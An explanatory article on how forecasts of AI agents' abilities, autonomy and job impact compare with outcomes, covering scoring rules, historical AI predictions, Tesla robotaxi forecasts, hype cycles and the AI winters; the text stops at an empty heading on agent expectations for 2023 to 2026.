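# How forecasts of AI agents' abilities and autonomy compare with what happened

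## What does it mean for a forecast about AI agents to be calibrated?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human help. Company executives, researchers and commentators keep predicting when agents will work on their own and when they will take over people's jobs. Many of the dates they named have passed, so the predictions can be compared with what happened.

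Calibration, the usual standard for comparing forecasts with what happened, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is calibrated, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Meteorologists worked out much of the method, since they forecast rain every day and soon learn whether it fell. Forecasts about AI agents are harder to judge this way because there are far fewer of them, they are often vague, and people who seem to be predicting the same thing are often predicting different things.

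### What makes a forecast checkable

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For a yes/no question, this is just the probability of "yes". The prediction "agents will handle most customer calls by 2027" can't be checked for calibration unless it comes with a probability. It also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true, which would have to define "handle" and "most".

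Good criteria are hard to write in this field because the central terms are loosely defined. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent. OpenAI emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and tool use. The label can apply both to a program that merely calls a tool and to one that pursues a long objective alone.

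An AI system's autonomy is, roughly, the length, variety and importance of the work it completes without a person stepping in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. The paper treats autonomy as separate from ability, because a developer can make the same model with the same tools ask permission at every step or at none. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the field has no standard way of measuring autonomy.

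Whether a forecast came true can depend on the measure used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares two. The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model, it was nearly five hours. The second is how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works without interruption. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was around 42 minutes. The two figures are compatible because the time horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage in a test with no human involved, while the second measure describes how long the agent runs when users are free to interrupt it. A forecast that "agents will work alone for hours by January 2026" would have been right if it meant the time horizon and wrong if it meant typical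 uninterrupted work in Claude Code.

Forecasts can be hard to score even when the criterion is precise. In a survey run by the AI Digest, an online publication, 421 people forecast how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by the research group Epoch AI, and the question was never resolved. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI first recorded a year-end result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the apparent error.

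### Tests, real work and jobs

Forecasts about AI agents predict one of three things. Some predict a test score, which measures how well an agent does on a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way. Others predict success in real work, meaning whether agents complete tasks that someone needed done, to a standard that person accepts. The rest predict when agents will replace a job function, which happens only when employers stop paying people to do it.

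Progress on one target need not carry over to the next. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research skills on tidy problems with quick feedback, but Epoch AI points out that real AI research involves codebases of millions of lines and many strands of work at once. Even an agent that succeeds at real tasks may leave employment unchanged, because the tasks are only part of a job or because cheaper service brings in more customers.

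FrontierMath is a test of extremely hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score the AI Digest survey quoted at its launch was 2%, which rose to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median participant forecast 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%.

Another forecast for the same year, this one about jobs, did much worse. In April 2024 K Krithivasan, chief executive of the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services, predicted "minimal" need for call centres in as soon as a year, according to the Australian Financial Review's *AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business* (2024). In the Philippines, which has a large call-centre industry, the contact-centre and business-process workforce grew 4% in 2025, from 1.62 million to 1.68 million, according to industry figures reported in Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68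 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026).

Krithivasan left some room for error. "As soon as a year" names the earliest date, and CX Today's *AI will make call centers obsolete, predicts Tata Consultancy Services head* quotes the qualification "in an ideal phase". AI may still be affecting these jobs even though their number grew in 2025. Nearshore Americas reports that the country's outsourcing association has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. Still, a growing workforce is nowhere near minimal. Anyone who had correctly predicted the mathematics scores and inferred from them that call centres would be empty would have been wrong about the jobs.

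### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If 30% of past claims that an agent would master some task within a year came true, then 30% is the base rate for claims of that kind. A forecaster who answers "30%" to every such claim will be calibrated as long as that rate holds, but won't help a manager decide which of two agents to buy.

Statisticians call a forecast "climatological", a term borrowed from weather forecasting, if it gives the long-run average and ignores current conditions. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that such a forecast is always reliable, his word for calibrated, though few people would call it very informative. It lacks sharpness, the term Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use for how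 concentrated a forecast is. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to their being calibrated. Calibration comes first because a forecaster can be sharp just by saying 99% about everything.

The base rate is still a valuable standard for judging forecasts. A forecaster who knows something about particular agents should be able to beat it, and one who can't would do better to use the base rate as their forecast.

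### Scoring a set of forecasts

To compare forecasters, one needs a number that takes in both qualities. The most common is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes/no question with stated probability p and outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not):

Brier score = (p − y)²

The forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25.

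Squaring the gap gives forecasters an incentive to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so they do best by stating q. The unsquared gap between p and y doesn't give this incentive, because someone who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when stating your true belief is the only way to get the best expected score.

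The logarithmic score is also strictly proper:

Logarithmic score = −log(the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened)

As with the Brier score, a lower logarithmic score is better. The two differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster says 99% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, is 4.6. It has no maximum, so a forecast of 100% that proves false gets an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different strictly proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, so contest organizers should choose a rule that suits the contest's purpose.

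For example, if a forecaster gives an 80% probability to each of ten claims about what agents will do by the end of the year, and six come true, the six true claims score 0.04 each and the four false ones score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.28. The table compares this average with the scores for other answers to the same ten questions.

| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
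| 80% for all ten | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% for five claims (four came true), 40% for the other five (two came true) | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Most of the overconfident forecaster's claims came true, but the forecaster still did worse than someone who put 50% on everything. Stating 60% would have been enough to beat the 50% forecaster, and there are ways to correct such overconfidence in advance.

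Bröcker's decomposition of the score explains the differences. Any strictly proper score equals the uncertainty in the events, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus a penalty for poor calibration. When six claims in ten come true, the uncertainty part of the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Forecasting 60% for every claim earns no credit and no penalty. Forecasting 80% for every claim adds a penalty of (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The forecaster in the last row is calibrated at both levels and separates likelier claims from less likely ones, which earns a credit of 0.04.

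When a question about agents asks for a quantity, such as a score or a date, forecasters usually give an interval. An 80% interval of 30% to 50% for next year's result on some test means the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the result will fall in that range. If the forecaster is calibrated, about 80% of outcomes across many such questions will fall inside their intervals, a check known as interval coverage. If only half do, the forecaster was overconfident. If all of them do, the intervals were too wide. Because an interval from 0% to 100% would cover every result but give no information, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, also considers length. It calls a method sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast. A single-number forecast, such as the 40% for FrontierMath, can be checked for error but not for coverage.

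### Why the scores of AI forecasts prove less than they seem to

Checking calibration works best with hundreds of questions, and forecasts about AI rarely include that many. In a large 2022 tournament on existential risks, only 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and only some of those concerned AI.

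With so few questions, luck plays a large part. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to ten unrelated claims will see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time, so the poor result in the table is weak evidence of overconfidence. The forecasting platform Metaculus had the same problem in 2023, when it reviewed its 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI. Its users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and critics had called its performance close to chance. A simulation showed that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were close calls. This is a fair defence against the charge of guessing, but it does not establish that the crowd was calibrated.

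Participants in the AI Digest survey gave median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every question, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the weapons question. A fourth question, on persuasion, had a median of 40% but was abandoned when OpenAI reorganised its risk categories and dropped that one. If OpenAI had kept the category, the average would have been 0.28 with a raised rating and 0.23 without, so the reorganisation affected whether the forecasts look better or worse than chance.

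Larger samples help, at least in detecting large differences. Ben Wilson and John Bash of Metaculus compared professional forecasters with AI systems on 96 shared questions and found that the professionals were better. The margins of error were too wide, however, to tell whether the AI systems had been gaining on them over three quarters.

Counting questions also overstates the evidence, because one surprising model can make a forecaster wrong about many of them at once. The forecasts for 2025 covered software engineering, mathematics, computer use and other skills, but the announcement of o3 alone raised the best score from 55.0% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI finds that scores on the survey's tests tend to move together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of ability.

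If all ten claims in the earlier example had depended on whether a single model lived up to its promise, a calibrated forecaster who gave each of them 80% would see all ten fail one time in five, for a very poor Brier score of 0.64, and all ten succeed otherwise, for an excellent 0.04. If the claims were independent, all ten would fail about once in ten million tries. Real sets of questions usually fall somewhere between these two cases. By a standard formula, ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another provide about as much information about a forecaster's average error as two independent questions would. The Metaculus simulation treated every question as independent, so it probably understates the role of luck.

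A single missed date proves little about a stated probability. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. None did. An event with a 60% chance fails to happen two times in five, so this miss is compatible with both good and bad judgement. Someone who thought it equally likely that McLau's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time or only 20% of the time should shift modestly afterwards, to two-to-one odds in favour of the lower figure.

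How much a miss should count depends on the forecaster's confidence. The same review marks as false a prediction that Manus, a general-purpose agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. The author gave no probability or hedge. If the author was 99% sure, the miss is strong evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster would be wrong about only one in a hundred such claims. If the author meant only "quite possible", the miss is almost no evidence of poor calibration.

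## How often have past claims of imminent machine ability come true?

People have been predicting the imminent arrival of capable machines since the 1950s. One missed date proves little about a forecaster, but a long record of claims can supply a base rate. That rate depends heavily on which claims one counts. The best-known claims mostly failed, and later accounts have made some of them sound bolder than they were.

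### Simon, Minsky and the Fifth Generation

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

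Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such statements to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that later writers often exaggerate them. Simon's sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. Simon expected these to include rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. The claim about ability was still wrong, because no machine of 1980 could do "any work". But Simon was not forecasting the end of human employment, so the quotation is poor evidence about predictions of job replacement.

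Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". Because he wrote "may", the claim can't be scored as right or wrong. In 1967 he made a firmer forecast, that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, that forecast failed in the late 1990s.

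The prediction most often attributed to Minsky comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, which quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. A researcher who had spent time with the reporter complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The quotation is too unreliable to count as Minsky's forecast.

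Many experts at the time expected a longer wait. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. No computer matched the full range of an adult's intelligence by 2022, so the 42% were right.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States set up a research consortium in response, and Britain restored funding it had cut during the first "AI winter". The project built parallel computers for logical reasoning but did not produce intelligent machines. Muehlhauser thinks most of the excitement of the 1980s was about expert systems, more modest programs that encoded specialists' rules for one narrow task. Some of these worked, and by 1986 one that configured customers' orders was saving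 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year.

### Elon Musk and the driverless taxi

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has predicted a date for some form of self-driving Tesla every year since 2013. The table lists some of these predictions.

| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Teslas still needed a driver at the end of 2017 |
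| April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020 |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than a human in 2021 | Teslas still needed a driver |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy in 2023 | Teslas still needed a driver |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June 2025 | The service opened in June with a safety monitor in each car |
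| July 2025 | Robotaxis for probably half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with staff in the cars |

Tesla began removing the monitors in Austin in January 2026. By late November its taxis ran with no supervisor in the car in eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida, while its Bay Area cars still had safety drivers. The fleet has grown quickly. In early September The Texas Tribune (2026) reported just over 200 unsupervised cars, citing the monitoring site Robotaxi Tracker. Three months later the same site's count for the whole fleet was above 1,300, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In November the Texas register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 vehicles from Waymo, Google's sister company, but a registered car may not be carrying riders, as Teslarati's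 *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out.

Even the highest of these figures is less than 0.2% of the million robotaxis that Musk forecast for 2020. Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August, while Tesla announced 10 million in December without making clear whether that included supervised driving.

Musk has done better with specific steps a few weeks or months away. Tesla opened the Austin service on the day he had tentatively named earlier that month, and began building its two-seat Cybercab in April 2026 as planned, though slowly. Another of his forecasts falls due at the end of 2026. In January he expected fully autonomous cars by then in dozens of major cities and in between a quarter and half of the United States, if regulators approved.

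Musk's forecasts would add more than twenty misses to any list of failed AI claims if each were counted separately. But they are far from independent, because most of them restate a single belief, that the remaining technical problems would be solved in about a year or two.

### What collections of old forecasts can show

Anecdotes can't show how often forecasts come true, so researchers have gathered forecasts in bulk. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

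Just over a third of the predicted dates fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering only weak evidence of such a preference. It could also arise without one, because someone who thinks human-level AI has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year will always say that it becomes more likely than not in about twenty years.

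The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether the person making a prediction was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups of forecasters. The share of predicted dates that were 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence, 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else.

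Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) but argued that other evidence still supports the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Experts disagree widely, and many of their past predictions have proved wrong. Research on expertise also suggests that people learn to judge well when they repeat a task and get quick feedback, and forecasting human-level AI allows neither.

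But the database can't provide a base rate. A forecast of human-level AI by 1990 can be marked wrong in 1991, but no such forecast can be marked right until human-level AI exists. Until then, every forecast that has come due is a failure, however good the forecasters are. The 15 failures out of 15 therefore show that some people predicted human-level AI too early, and they are weak evidence about the 80 forecasts that were still open.

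The sample of past forecasts is also lopsided. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned set of 65 forecasts, compares people who volunteered a prediction in public with similar people who answered surveys. The public predictions gave dates about a decade earlier, as one would expect if people with exciting views are keener to publish them. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

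Muehlhauser's review was better at establishing what people had said than how often they were right. Most early AI papers gave no dates, so there is little record of researchers who expected slow progress. One exception was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser guesses that a careful investigator in the 1960s would have agreed with Shannon, but admits that hindsight makes this hard to know. A later review, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, could draw few lessons from old forecasts in any field, because they were often vague, rarely came with probabilities and usually had no baseline for comparison.

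### A record of one-year forecasts

Forecasts with short deadlines can soon be checked, unlike open-ended ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades its own predictions a year later. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it marked 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Partial hits were right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an investment.

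The base rate is therefore 33 of 69 claims, or 48%. Giving half credit for partial hits raises it to 57%, and full credit raises it to 67%. If the 69 claims were independent draws from a larger pool of similar claims, the pool's rate without partial credit could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 60%.

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, so the reasons published with each verdict are important. Its *AI predictions for 2027* lists all 69 predictions, and several of those graded as hits fall short of their own wording. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. They counted a model that scored 89.53% against the record of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. They also predicted that game-playing agents of a new design would surpass humans in rich environments, and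 gave themselves a hit for "progress in this direction". They changed a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company to "acquires or builds" before grading it a hit, even though they say they never edit a prediction after publication.

Counting those three hits as misses lowers the strict rate to 43%. The authors have also sometimes graded themselves harshly. They gave only partial credit to their 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate, although their own comment on it begins with "Yes". Generous grading seems to change the rate by a few percentage points, less than the choice of how to count partial hits does.

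Such forecasts can be harder than they look. Only two of the ten 2025 predictions were hits. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had said when they came out that they "mostly seem like matters of course". Its example, the prediction that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, was a miss.

### Choosing a reference class

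Answering "48%" to all 69 questions would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, about the same as answering "50%" every time. A more useful forecast needs a narrower reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes, and the base rate depends heavily on which class is chosen. The last five rows of the table use the State of AI Report's own verdicts, count only full hits, and partly overlap.

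| Reference class | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by a date that had passed (Armstrong and Sotala) | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| All one-year forecasts | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| One-year forecasts, except five that predicted no real change | 29 of 64 | 45% |
| One-year forecasts about a benchmark, leaderboard or game | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| One-year forecasts that AI tools would win users, audiences or a place in companies' work | 5 of 11 | 45% |
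| One-year forecasts that mention agents | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Claims about tests came true more often than claims about deployment, as one might expect, since a product needs the cooperation of many people besides its developers to succeed. But the numbers are small, and if both kinds of claim had the same chance of coming true, luck alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in nine. Two of the six hits on tests are also among the doubtful ones above, and leaving them out lowers the share to 57%. The only hit among the forecasts that mention agents is doubtful too.

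A narrower class of past claims is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and any claim belongs to several classes. One of the report's open predictions for 2027 is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the underlying model. The report labels this a research prediction, and 56% of its past research predictions were hits. But the prediction is also about agents, which would suggest 20%, and it depends on success in real work, where the nearest class gives 45%. Nothing in the claim determines which of these rates is right, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. A forecaster who picks the class after deciding on an answer can justify almost any number, so it is safer to choose the class first or to report the rate under several.

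The claims people happen to come across also distort their estimates of the rate. Most people know about Simon's twenty-year prediction, Musk's million robotaxis, and perhaps the prediction that hospitals would soon not need radiologists, and from these they would put the base rate near zero. Overestimating is just as easy. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes eleven of its forecasters' best predictions, ten of them hits and one a partial hit. A reader who saw only those eleven would estimate at least 91%, but the same forecasters' full record gives 48%. The page states the full record too, but people who quote a forecaster's successes seldom include the total number of predictions.

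### Whether old failures still count

A common reply to this history is that claims from before 2020 differ in kind from today's. Simon and Minsky had no measurements of progress to extrapolate, while today's forecasters can watch test scores climb from month to month. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and insight supports this reply. They argue that people are fairly good at predicting grind, meaning results that follow from enough work and money, but bad at predicting insights. If AI now advances mainly by grind, the failures of the 1960s are weak evidence about the next few years. However, they add that the forecaster must first show that no new insight is necessary.

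Recent forecasts that proved too slow support the reply. Most experts were surprised by how quickly language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. *Through a Glass Darkly*, in Asterisk, compares forecast dates for AI milestones with actual ones. By its account, AI could write simple algorithms in Python in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, and give good answers to open-ended factual questions in 2022, four years ahead. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls thinking that people who staked their careers on AI about a decade ago were making a bad bet. He now thinks it paid off spectacularly. Selection may affect this evidence too, since Matthews's examples include a co-founder of Anthropic, and people whose bets fail are less likely to become examples.

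Many other forecasts expected progress too soon. The same Asterisk comparison includes forecasts that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds in 2020 and fold laundry as well as the best humans in mid-2021. AI had done neither when the magazine published the comparison. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. Musk's forecast for half the US population and the State of AI Report's forecast for agent shopping both date from 2025, well into the period of fast measured progress.

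The State of AI Report's predictions have not come true more often as AI has rapidly improved. The success rate was 50% for the 14 predictions made in 2018 and 2019, and 47% for the 55 made since. This is probably because forecasters make more ambitious predictions as the technology improves. In 2018 the report predicted a breakthrough in the computer game StarCraft, and in 2025 it predicted that agents would carry out a scientific discovery from hypothesis to finished paper. Both were ambitious for their time. The success rate depends on how ambitious predictions are relative to the pace of progress, so it can stay the same even when progress speeds up.

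So the reply is partly right, because the early failures are a poor guide to how fast test scores will rise. Forecasters who relied on them in 2021 would have been too pessimistic about language models. The failures are more relevant to claims that machines will soon work unsupervised among the public, since Musk's forecasts failed in much the same way in 2025 as in 2015.

Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. That did not happen in time, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Chess computers and driverless Teslas also arrived after the forecasters' deadlines. A low success rate for "within a year" predictions is therefore a reason to expect delay,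 but a much weaker reason to think the predicted event will never happen.

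## Do expectations of AI follow a hype cycle?

The "hype cycle" is a popular model in which excitement about a new technology rises sharply, collapses, and then recovers as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, has published hype cycle charts since 1995. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) observed that Silicon Valley technologists tend to answer doubts about AI's profits by saying that a slump and a comeback are normal in the hype cycle. If the model were reliable, forecasters could discount today's enthusiasm for AI agents and expect agents to recover from the next disappointment.

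### What the curve claims

The chart has time along the bottom and expectations up the side. Gartner divides the curve into five phases:

1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: more people use the product, but there is more hype than proof that it works.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
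4. Slope of Enlightenment: early adopters see some benefits, and others begin to understand how to adapt the technology.
5. Plateau of Productivity: more users see real benefits, and the technology becomes mainstream.

Steinert and Leifer explain in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010) that Gartner's curve combines two theories. In one, expectations rise and fall in bursts. In the other, the S-curve, a technology develops slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The curve therefore mostly shows opinion in its early part and use in its later part.

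The Irish Times reports in *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* that Gartner uses stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries to help place each technology on the curve, and that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. Because that range is so wide, a technology's position on the curve is little help in predicting the next one to three years.

Technologies do not always move forwards along the hype cycle. Gartner placed cloud AI services on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2023 and at the bottom of the Trough of Disillusionment in 2024, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024).

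### How many technologies follow it

Steinert and Leifer examined Gartner's hype cycles for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating electricity from gasified coal), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and search requests. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and suggested that Gartner base its placements on an explicit mathematical model. The comparison casts doubt on how Gartner draws the curve, but three technologies from one industry are too few to show how often the curve fails.

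Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies there too. They kept the idea of hype but proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

In the same year, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts, starting with the first. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the placements had held up "Not that well." Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) gives the example of speech recognition, which looked almost mature in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

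The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Cloud computing became widespread without a bust. Others, such as carbon nanotubes, boomed and have not come back. The Economist also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough did not rise again.

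On that figure, about 40% of technologies that fall into the trough recover, so someone who predicts recovery after every slump would be wrong more often than right. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because if cycles can last 30 years, some of the technologies that The Economist counted as lost may still recover. The estimate also relies on Gartner's placements, which the earlier studies found unreliable.

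### The two AI winters

AI has gone through booms and busts. The busts, when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply, are called "AI winters." Most histories describe two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s.

An earlier collapse, in machine translation, followed the same pattern. In 1954 a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and the researchers predicted that machine translation would be solved within a few years. The American government funded research for a decade. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of scientists the government had set up to assess the results, issued a damning report, and most of the funding ended.

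In Britain, the setback came from a 1973 report on AI by James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but opposed funding attempts to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. The report's independence is doubtful. Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that Britain's Science Research Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, and writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

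American funding also tightened because laws passed in 1969 and 1973 restricted the Defense Department, the main sponsor of AI, to research with a clear military use. Its research agency, DARPA, moved money out of robotics after Lighthill's report and an American review that raised similar questions. But the established centres lost less than the word "winter" suggests. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) found that DARPA's funding of Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell as controls tightened from 1969, although the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results.

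One of DARPA's cuts came after researchers and officials disagreed about whether a programme had succeeded, because it had no clear resolution criterion. The five-year speech recognition programme began in 1971 at $3 million a year and aimed for a system that could understand 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but no one had settled the details of the test at the start. DARPA ended the programme without paying for the planned second stage. When the agency returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, it agreed the tests with researchers in advance.

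Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books. This evidence suggests that confidence fell at a few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the histories, while interest grew elsewhere. But membership doesn't measure funding, so both accounts can be true.

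The second winter was much broader. The boom before it rested on expert systems and fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1983, DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, which planned to spend $1 billion over ten years and aimed to build, among other things, a driverless land vehicle for the army. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes new companies, corporate AI groups, and good jobs for anyone with a few months of AI experience.

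In 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a "worst case scenario" at the field's main American conference, in which within five years Strategic Computing would fail, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would collapse and no one would be able to get money for AI. He called it unlikely. By the end of the decade most of it was happening, although some of the companies survived.

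Confidence collapsed this time because of the cost of using the products. Software that was supposed to replace scarce experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation, which had the best-known expert system, employed 59 technical staff to look after its systems. Few companies could afford that. Makers of computers designed for AI software lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the driverless vehicle.

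Federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing, still rose through the late 1980s, from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. Anyone who judged the field's prospects by the 1988 budget would have missed the downturn.

### Expectations of agents, 2023 to 2026

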